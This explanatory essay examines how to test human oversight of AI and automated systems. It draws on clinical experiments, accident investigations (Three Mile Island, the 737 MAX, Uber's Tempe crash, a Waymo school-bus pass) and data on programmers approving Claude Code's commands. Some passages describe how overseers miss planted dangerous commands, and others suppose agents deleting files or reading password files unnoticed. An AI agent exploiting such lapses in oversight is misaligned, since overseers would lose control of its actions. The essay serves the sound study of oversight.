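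In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several explanation formats with radiologists who used a language model. They found that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, while a differential diagnosis, which lists the conditions that could explain the findings, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Doctors know the differential diagnosis well, so a developer relying on its own judgement might have chosen it. The study is a good argument for testing with the people who will use the system, although it concerns the AI's output more than the oversight procedure.

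In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology check an AI system's sources before deciding whether to accept its answer, a step that seems obviously useful in an oversight procedure. Each physician first answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the answer of CORA, a system that combines a language model with a search of guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and judged whether each source it cited supported the answer. After that, they could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

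In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Checking the sources may have exposed wrong answers with poor support while making wrong answers with convincing sources more persuasive.

With so few decisions, the exact percentages are uncertain, and the questions on which CORA's sources looked convincing may have been harder. No group saw CORA's answers without having to judge the sources, so the study does not show what effect the check had. But whoever writes such a check into a procedure probably expects it only to help. Comparing overseers who have the check with others who don't would show whether it does.

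A procedure can also specify when the overseer looks at the AI's answer. *AI Consilium* mentions a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues with two arrangements, in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second.<br>

Both led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, so a hospital could reasonably choose either until it has compared the two in tests with its own staff.

### How far the results carry over to work

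The nurses in the pilot study saw a system that was wrong 52% of the time, and feedback after each case made this obvious. Few hospitals would keep such a system. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) notes that high accuracy can make people more likely to miss the remaining errors, so nurses with a more accurate system might catch fewer than half of its errors. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern, that radiologists may unknowingly shift their threshold for reporting cancer when they see more cancers than usual.

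In some experiments the AI makes fewer errors, so fewer decisions show how people respond to a wrong answer. On 192 of the questions in the dermatology study, CORA was wrong about one time in eight, and it made those errors itself. Only 48 of the study's 736 decisions gave a physician the chance to abandon a correct answer for CORA's wrong one.

Other features of these experiments probably make people look worse than they are. A nurse at work can walk over to the patient, measure the temperature again or ask a colleague, but in a written case she has only the text. In the pilot study, nurses also had to judge diagnoses, although Choudhury and colleagues say the study was not meant to test the nurses' competence in diagnosis.

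Some of the participants may not have been nurses or physicians, because the researchers recruited them through a paid online panel and did not verify their credentials. Laypeople are cheaper and easier to find than professionals, and may be good enough for testing whether a sentence is ambiguous. But a layperson who misses a wrong diagnosis may not know enough medicine, so her error is weak evidence about the guidance.

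None of the participants could harm a patient or lose a job. The nurses played for points, and the human-resources professionals earned about six euros on average. Real consequences could make people more careful, or more reluctant to overrule a system that might turn out to be right. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) introduced one such consequence in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, 12 of them with a wrong AI result, and the researchers varied what they told the radiologists about whether the AI's results would stay on file. Researchers testing an oversight procedure could similarly tell some nurses that a supervisor will review their overrides.

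Some artificiality is hard to avoid. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington, whose team studied how simulated AI advice affects the choice of job candidates, says in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* that real hiring data is almost impossible to get. An invented system also lets researchers decide exactly how biased the advice is. Artificial conditions may be good enough for comparing two versions of a procedure, since both groups face the same conditions, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many errors overseers will catch at work.

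### Supervising software agents

In all of these experiments, people judged one finished recommendation at a time, and nothing happened until they had decided. A software agent, by contrast, may take hundreds of actions in an hour. Each may look reasonable to the engineer supervising it, but a combination of them may cause harm, and the agent may have deleted files before she notices. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues leaves open how people could oversee such autonomous systems.

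The findings about single recommendations probably apply best when the agent asks for permission before a particular action, because the engineer then accepts or rejects a proposal, much as a physician accepts or rejects a suggested diagnosis. But rejecting the proposal may stop work the engineer wants to finish, while a physician who rejects a diagnosis can carry on with her own.

Researchers could adapt the same method by having engineers supervise an agent for several hours on a disposable copy of a system. The researchers would plant a few harmful actions among the routine ones. Some engineers would have a general instruction to review what the agent does. Others would have a list of actions that always need a closer look, such as deleting backups or changing access rights. The researchers would count the harmful actions each group stopped and the harmless ones it blocked. They should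 also plant a harmful action that is not on the list, because engineers with a list may stop looking for anything else.

### Problems that no wording can solve

A pessimistic reading of these experiments is that overseers fail for reasons unrelated to the text. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), which *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better than physicians without it, but they took longer and did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 alone. They should have done better than GPT-4 alone if they had caught its errors without rejecting its good advice. Better wording would not give them any medical knowledge they lacked.

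Lack of time is another obstacle. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the kinds of answers the AI graded badly.

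Participants in the workshops said they needed a clear understanding of their role and tasks. Better guidance could have specified which answers to check first, but participants still would not have had enough time to read all 82 carefully. A university that requires its staff to do this does not have enough staff for the task.

The pessimist may be right about many systems, but that is a reason to test the procedure. The test team can vary the conditions to find the cause. For example, it can give some nurses more time for the same cases. If they catch more faults, the ward needs more staff or fewer alerts.

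Wording can help when people have doubts but don't act on them. The nurses in the pilot study trusted wrong recommendations less, but still accepted half of them. A step such as "if a low rating surprises you, examine the patient" might lead nurses to act on some of those doubts. It might also send them to many patients who are fine, so the team should test the page with and without it.

If nothing helps, the developer at least has a realistic figure for its risk analysis. If the analysis assumed that nurses catch 95% of faulty ratings, but they catch only 50% in the test, ten times as many faulty ratings get past them as the developer assumed. The developer then has to make the system more accurate, add a second safeguard or restrict where hospitals use it.

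## Accidents and inspections that exposed untested procedures

Unlike the researchers who ran those experiments, accident investigators study how people at work respond to real system failures. They can often establish what the developer expected an operator to do, and they can learn much of what the operator did from recorders, cameras and logs. In the four cases here, what operators did differed from what the developer expected. Two cases, a nuclear plant and an airliner, involved automation but no AI, so they bear on AI oversight only by analogy. The other two, a self-driving test car and a robotaxi, involved AI that people oversaw.

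### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that a control room light had misled the operators. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but they took it to mean that the valve had closed. They disregarded other signs of the leak, which lasted more than two hours.

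An emergency cooling system came on automatically. But the operators had learned to maintain a specified water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure in the cooling circuit. The water level in the tank was high even though the reactor was losing water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

The emergency procedures depended on operators recognising such a leak and knowing how to stop it. The procedure for a stuck relief valve omitted that the reactor would keep losing coolant until operators closed a second valve. According to the President's Commission, the procedures were very confusing, and operators could read them as instructions to take the actions they took.

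Operators had already made the same mistake in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, where they wrongly turned off the emergency cooling during a similar incident. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed more precise instructions. Nobody acted on the warning, which the President's Commission believed could have prevented the accident. The company had also not told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors. In April 1978, it received a report from an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company, who questioned how operators might respond if the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never told its customers about the concern.

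The incident at Davis-Besse gave the supplier much of the information a usability test would have, because it showed trained operators making a particular dangerous error. A test would not have helped either if the supplier had treated the findings as it treated the incident.

A screen used in AI oversight could mislead people in the same way as the light. If the sepsis system's screen reads "suspended" as soon as the clinical lead presses the button, the lead may not notice that one ward is still receiving alerts. A test on a working copy would reveal this problem only if the team deliberately made a suspension fail.

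### Inspections of the rewritten procedures

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to reanalyse possible accidents and improve their emergency procedures. Each plant also had to describe how it would verify and validate the new procedures and train its operators on them, according to an NRC review plan. Verification compares a procedure with its technical basis and with the plant, while validation checks whether operators can use it. Validation has a broader meaning here than it does for medical devices, since a plant could validate a procedure partly by talking it through at a table.

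Some plans went much further. In a validation plan that the engineering firm OEI wrote for one plant, observers would watch operators handle simulated emergencies in real time. The criteria included whether the tasks were within the operators' physical and mental capabilities and whether the staff on shift could finish the steps in time. This procedure is close to the validation test that the FDA describes.

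The NRC first inspected whether plants were doing what they had promised in their descriptions. According to its own history of the issue, it suspended that programme in early 1988 and concentrated on whether the procedures were technically sound and usable. The second question is more useful, because a plant can have a validation programme on paper and still have procedures that its operators cannot follow. The inspections covered 28 plants. The NRC published its findings in April 1989 as NUREG-1358, which its *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* cites. A supplement, announced in the NRC's *Issuance of supplement 1 to NUREG-1358* (1992), covered inspections up to September 1991.

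At the Cooper plant in Nebraska, an NRC inspection team walked through the emergency procedures and looked at the special tools they required. The team also examined the plant's own validation programme and whether the staff could perform the procedures correctly. At another plant in 1988, nine years after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC found labels in the procedures that did not match those on the control panels. The plant still had no working simulator of its own control room on which operators could try the procedures. It had to repeat its table-top review and walk-throughs, then validate the procedures again once it had a simulator.

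A mismatched label is easy to find by checking the page against the panel itself. An author who works from drawings will miss it, and a specialist who reviews only the text might too. For the sepsis page, the equivalent check is to open the live system and see whether the menu still uses the same names as the page. Testing whether a night shift can follow the page takes more work, and most hospitals have no simulator for it.

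### The pilots Boeing assumed

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS was automated but followed fixed rules rather than using AI, and one faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the angle reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

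*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing expected pilots to respond if MCAS activated by mistake. The NTSB investigates transport accidents in the United States independently of companies and regulators. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the stabiliser's movement and correct it at once. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser: hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, set two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim (which adjusts the stabiliser), and trim by hand.

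Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. These assumptions led Boeing to rate the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training, so an optimistic assumption about pilots can also weaken the requirements for equipment.

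Boeing had tested the assumption by having pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, and they did so again after Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016. But the tests only moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the fault that might cause the movement. The pilots therefore did not have to deal with the other effects of a faulty sensor, which would have made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB does not say whether these pilots resembled airline crews.

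Three airline crews later faced the whole combination. On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, the pilots noticed after several trim movements that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain set the trim switches to cutout, switched the trim back on, saw the problem return and set the switches to cutout again. The crew worked through three checklists and finished the flight with manual trim.

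On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October 2018, a different crew countered more than 20 automatic movements in six minutes but did not fully correct the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew had discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim moved again, which suggests the switches were no longer in cutout. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

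The three crews responded differently, and none did what Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots' responses. Its seven recommendations to the FAA include taking all possible alerts into account, developing proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and designing systems that make it clearer what to do first. The FAA and industry had already complained in a joint 2002 study that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

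Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered an expanded procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It described the signs of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. The instruction was clear, but the Ethiopian crew apparently did not follow it. The flight data cannot show whether they had forgotten it, never absorbed it or saw no better option. A useful test would have put crews in an aircraft that was already badly out of trim, with the column shaking, and checked whether they could follow the new instruction to the end.

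Boeing also changed the MCAS software to add layers of protection. In 2020, airline crews helped evaluate the revised checklists before the aircraft returned to service. These crews were more like the intended users than a manufacturer's own pilots would have been.

A single fault in an AI system can also produce several symptoms. If the laboratory feed to the sepsis system stops, nurses may face wrong risk scores, warnings about missing data and a doctor phoning for results. A test that simulates only the wrong scores would probably make the nurses look quicker and more accurate than they would be on the ward.

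### A safety operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An AI driving system still in development was controlling the car, and the person in the driver's seat was there to oversee the system.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how much the design depended on the operator. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as one. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous positions with each change. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second to check that the danger was real and to let the operator take over, without telling her it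 was doing so. The first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. If a crash had become unavoidable by then, the system was designed not to brake hard, even to reduce the force of the impact.

Uber's procedure required the operator to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. The company prohibited mobile phone use, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. On her first pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds. At 45 mph, the speed limit there, a car covers about a third of a mile in that time. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had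 two to four seconds to prevent it.

Uber's operators trained for at least three weeks, practised on a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies, and had to pass a written test and a driving test. Short staged tests like these cannot show whether an operator will keep watching for hours when nothing goes wrong. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving and had received an award for her overall performance.

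The NTSB calls the problem automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully than they should, typically because it rarely fails. It concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk, although studies of air traffic control and industrial monitoring had found complacency long before. Uber also had its own evidence from cameras that filmed the operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used the recordings to identify 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and it dismissed nine and retrained nine. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

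In autumn 2017, Uber reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. It said a new tablet made recording events simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard, since a second person could have spotted a hazard or reminded her of her duties. Uber could have used the cameras it already had to compare one-person and two-person crews over whole shifts.

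Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with a second person back in the car. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Nobody could sit in the driver's seat for more than four hours per shift, with a break after two. Uber also removed the one-second delay and stopped switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the others.

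The rule on phones was clear, so better wording would have changed little. A two-hour usability test would probably have found nothing wrong. The case is better evidence for testing, over a realistic length of time, whether people can sustain the task a procedure gives them. An engineer who supervises a software agent that rarely makes mistakes has a similar task.

### A question about a school bus

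The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a robotaxi's request for help from a remote assistant in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The empty car, operated by Waymo, approached a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out while it picked up children. The car stopped, as Texas law requires.

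It then sent a question to the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five cars driven by people also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the assistant replied.

The arrangement assumed that the person assisting remotely could judge the scene correctly. In this case, that person changed the AI system's correct response, which an evaluator would count as a needless override.

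The NTSB has not yet explained why the remote assistant answered "No." The question combines two conditions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the assistant could not see any signals. Poor video, time pressure or the sight of other cars driving past might have contributed, but these are guesses. It is also unclear whether Waymo had tried this question with remote assistants before using it on the road.

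A team could test this fairly cheaply by showing assistants recordings of school buses from different angles, with the signals on, off or hidden behind another vehicle. Half the assistants would get the single question and half would get two separate ones, with "I can't tell" as a possible answer. The team would count how often each group sent the car past a bus with its signals on. The test should also cover the assistants' other duties, because they do more than answer yes-or-no questions. After a Waymo car struck a pupil in Santa Monica, for example, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

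Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, notifying the US road safety regulator of an update for 3,067 vehicles, after Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The January incident came after the recall, as did another on 25 March, reported in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing*. The update may not have addressed the remote assistant's part of the problem, but the NTSB had not determined a probable cause in its account of 3 March. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

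### Judging with the outcome known

Two days after the NTSB published that preliminary account, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB had reported that the assistant gave a wrong answer, but it had not determined that human error led to the passing. Once people know how an event ended, they can easily blame the last person who could have prevented it, but the wrong answer is where an investigation of the question, the video and the training would begin.

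Hindsight can be just as unfair to developers. Babcock & Wilcox probably received many warnings, but we remember the one that came true, so it now looks impossible to ignore. A researcher could test whether the danger was visible in advance by giving specialists old emergency procedures from several plants, without saying which plant had an accident, and asking them to mark the dangerous steps. If they marked as many steps in the procedures from the other plants, the faults at Three Mile Island would be weaker evidence than they seem that the danger was visible in advance.

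This objection is weaker against the finding about the 737 MAX. US regulations already required that pilots be able to understand alerts in all foreseeable conditions, including several alerts at once. Someone who compared the simulator test plan with that rule before the first flight could have seen that the other alerts were missing. The NTSB's report was also limited in scope. According to an NTSB press release, Robert Sumwalt, its chairman at the time, said the report dealt with the assumptions and did not analyse what the pilots had done.

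### Several causes at once

At Three Mile Island, a valve, a light, a procedure, the operators' training and the supplier's silence all contributed to the accident. The NRC commissioned a separate study of how far control room design, training and procedures had caused the operators' errors. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Such lists don't show how much of the harm a better procedure would have prevented.

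Whether a test would have helped depends on whether it would have found the problem and what the developer would have done next. If Boeing's simulator tests had included the shaking column and the other alerts, some pilots would probably have taken longer to respond. That could have raised the hazard rating, and Boeing would then have had to meet stricter requirements for the system itself. At Three Mile Island, a test would have helped only if someone had chosen to stage a small leak. The NRC's licensing reviews had concentrated on large ones, and a test team might have done the same. In Tempe, a test team would have had to observe whole shifts to find the problem.

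A test can therefore miss the problem even with real operators and a good simulator. Boeing's test is the best evidence in these cases that the choice of scenarios matters as much as the decision to test.

### The procedures that never failed

Investigators study procedures that ended in an accident. Suppose 1,000 oversight procedures are in use and developers have tested only 50. If testing made no difference and one procedure in 50 led to an accident, there would be 19 accidents with untested procedures and one with a tested procedure. The accident rate would be the same in both groups, but someone who read all 20 reports might easily conclude that testing prevents accidents.

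Such a sample leaves out crews that handle a fault safely. The first Lion Air crew landed safely with the same aircraft and the same faulty readings as the crew that crashed on the next flight, and investigators took an interest in them only because of that crash. Other crews may have dealt with similar faults that few people heard about. Similarly, one wrong answer in Austin does not show how often remote assistants answer correctly. An assistant who is right 999 times out of 1,000 could produce the same incident report as one who is right half the time, though even the first would be a concern if the fleet asked thousands of questions a day.

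A single accident is enough to show that a particular assumption was wrong. Boeing assumed that trained pilots would respond in a certain way, and three crews did not. Uber relied on its operator to pay attention, but the operator was watching television. However, accident reports cannot show how often such assumptions fail, or how many of the failures testing would prevent.

Inspections show how common the faults are better than accidents do, because inspectors also visit plants that have had no accident. They do not show by themselves whether the faults would lead to harm. To test that, the NRC could have recorded how thoroughly each of the 28 plants had validated its procedures and then given their operators the same simulated emergencies. If operators at plants with thorough validation had made fewer errors, that would have been stronger evidence for testing than any of the accidents,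 provided those plants did not simply have better operators. Without waiting for a patient to die, a regulator could make the same comparison among hospitals that use the same AI system under different procedures.

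## Observation and interviews on AI oversight in daily use

On most days nothing goes wrong, so nobody investigates how an overseer works. Software logs, surveys and interviews can cover those days too. They include people who handle faults well, whom accident reports mostly leave out. Logs can also record habits over months. But because nobody planted the faults, it is often unclear which outputs the overseer should have rejected.

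### Approving a software agent's commands

Claude Code is a software agent that Anthropic sells to programmers. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The programmer then oversees the agent, and the permission prompt is most of the guidance she sees while she works.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that programmers approve 97% of these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. An approval rate alone cannot show whether oversight is careless. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests should be refused. A programmer who reads every request and makes no mistakes refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A colleague who refuses 30 at random without reading them also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the bad requests on average. Telling the two programmers apart requires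 knowing which requests were bad.

There are also good reasons to approve most requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A programmer who has decided what she wants has little reason to refuse ordinary steps. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that people read plans more closely than single commands, though a rejection may only mean that the user prefers another approach. Some of the 18 people whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed pay less attention when the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. Approving requests quickly there may be a sensible use of time.

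However, the 97% leaves out everything the agent does without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python script, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command, since a script can also delete files. Researchers can't tell from the logs whether users understood this when they wrote the rule, but they could find out in a usability test by asking users afterwards what the agent may now do.

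### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice dangerous requests. The testers worked on code in a test environment, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving the command had no effect. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour was being tested.

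Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is an experiment rather than observation of daily work, but it includes known faults, which the logs lack. The decline is also a reason to run longer usability tests, since a test that ended after a few prompts would have suggested a catch rate about three times the later one.

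The testers had no projects of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than programmers at work. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands they refused, so d′ and c are unknown. The testers may not have recognised the danger, or they may not have read the prompt. The decline during the session suggests they did not read it, because few professionals forget within a session what a destructive command looks like. If so, fewer prompts would help more than clearer ones. But if the vendor did not randomise the position of the dangerous prompt, the testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early.

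Anthropic had an interest in the result, because poor human performance supports its decision to have an automated check replace most permission prompts by default. It published the figures to explain that decision. The vendor recorded the approvals, so the study was run with some independence, but Anthropic commissioned it and reported the results.

For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions. This advice relies on an ability that most of the testers did not show. An engineer who sees three prompts a day, all about a hospital's live systems, may well do better than a tester reading her sixtieth. But this is an assumption, which a developer can test by planting a dangerous request among the three.

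### From approving to interrupting

Users oversee AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and half of all turns are shorter than about 45 seconds.

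Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy as they gain experience, from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But the default settings require manual approval, so some users may have just changed a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more of their input. And people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving those who trusted it more from the start.

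Even if the strategy did change, most interruptions seem to have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude sorted the reasons, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions to check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 203 programmers in August and September 2026. In that survey, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

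Interrupting also works only if the overseer can act before the agent does the damage. A programmer can stop an agent that spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but not one that deletes a folder in a second. In January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns each lasted more than 45 minutes. An uninterrupted turn of that length looks the same in the log whether the programmer was watching or away.

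Anthropic says that testing before release cannot reveal many of these patterns, and recommends that developers monitor their systems in use. For example, a validation test with people new to the system would miss the growth of automatic approval, because none of them has used it 750 times. Anthropic also argues against requiring a person to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The study with the dangerous command supports Anthropic's doubts about approval. But neither that study nor the usage data shows that people who watch and interrupt stop more harmful actions than people who approve each one.

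### What programmers say about their own checking

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. Most said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges (77%), or when a request is unexpected (64%).

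Overseers can reasonably save their attention for risky requests when there are too many to read. But this only works if they can recognise the risky ones at a glance, and a harmful command can look routine. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

People who check the agent's finished code carefully do not necessarily check its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 programmers carefully reviewed most or all of the code, but 61% of them often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did so, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Code review cannot replace checking the actions, because an agent that reads a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of the programmers said they logged or audited what the agent did.

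Knowing about the dangers was not associated with more care either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This does not show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, since people who follow such news may, for instance, be franker about their own habits. But developers should not expect a paragraph about past incidents to make overseers read the prompts.

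Programmers who inspected diffs, which show the lines that the agent has changed, less often approved four kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Only six of the 76 associations they tested were statistically significant, so this link still needs to be tested in an experiment. A developer could show some overseers a preview of what a command would change and others only the command, and plant the same dangerous requests for both groups.

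Although 83% of the programmers said agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

### Guidance that doctors never opened

At Penn State's medical centre in Hershey, Pennsylvania, a sepsis alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the record of an adult patient who met certain criteria. The doctor could open an "advisor" from the alert, with recent test results, suitable antibiotics and treatment orders. The alert followed fixed rules and was not AI, but the advisor closely resembled an oversight procedure because it gave doctors instructions on what to do next.

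*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports on a March 2022 survey of the hospital's trainee doctors. Of the 80 who knew about the alert, only nine had used the advisor. Twenty-three did not know they could open it from the alert, and 17 did not know it existed. Thirteen of the 80 were paediatric trainees, who had little reason to use a tool for adults, but excluding them raises the share of users only from 11% to 13%.

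A test before launch might have caught a fault in the screen. Some of the responses it offered doctors would silence the alert for a while, but none was labelled as doing so. Of the 80 doctors, 36 did not know how to silence it. Doctors also complained that the alert kept appearing for patients already on treatment. Of the 67 who found at least one of the tools unhelpful, 46 gave this as a reason, and 23 wanted an option saying that treatment had begun. Step 2 of the invented sepsis page was an attempt to solve the same problem.

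Only 92 of 673 trainees replied, and those the alert annoyed may have been more likely to reply. The percentages may be too high, but the missing labels were a fault whatever the response rate. Ignoring the advisor does not prove that anyone treated patients badly, since a doctor who already knows the treatment does not need to look it up.

Figures on dismissed AI alerts need the same caution. In a case Mirugwe reports, staff acknowledged 13% of Epic Sepsis Model alerts. According to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, an independent validation found that only 12% of that model's alerts were correct. If the same rate held in Mirugwe's case, 12 of every 100 alerts concerned a patient with sepsis. The 13 that staff acknowledged could have included all 12 of these, or only one or two if staff chose at random. The 13% may also leave out alerts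 that nurses acted on, because a nurse can go to the bedside without clicking anything.

*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study in which 180 nurses and 107 treating clinicians assessed 362 alerts from a sepsis warning system. Only 9% of the clinicians said that an alert had changed how they managed the patient, compared with 30% of the nurses. The others may have distrusted the alert, or they may have read it fully but already been treating the patient. In the studies reviewed in *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, staff valued predictions when the patient's data were unclear and when the alert came with specific interventions.

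Field data can also link overseers' responses to patient outcomes, which no simulation can do. Nurses and intensive care doctors helped design the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), an AI system for detecting sepsis developed at Johns Hopkins University. In a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Differences between patients or wards may explain some of this gap, since a well-staffed ward can respond faster and also gives better care in other ways. Mirugwe believes that staff involvement in the design helped TREWS do better than the Epic model, but acknowledges that the two also differ in their training data, what they predict and the support they had from hospitals.

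### An answer that arrives late

Some obstacles appear only once a system runs on a hospital's own network. In one emergency department, staff used an AI tool that looks for fractures on X-rays. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* reports that the 56 survey respondents found the tool easy to use and seemed to rely heavily on its diagnoses. But its analysis took eight minutes on average, which the researchers think may be the biggest barrier to using it.

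When AI results load slowly, a doctor with a full waiting room may decide before the result appears, and an instruction to compare it with her own reading then has no effect. A usability test with the results already loaded would not reveal this problem. The test team should measure how long results take at a working hospital and make participants wait as long.

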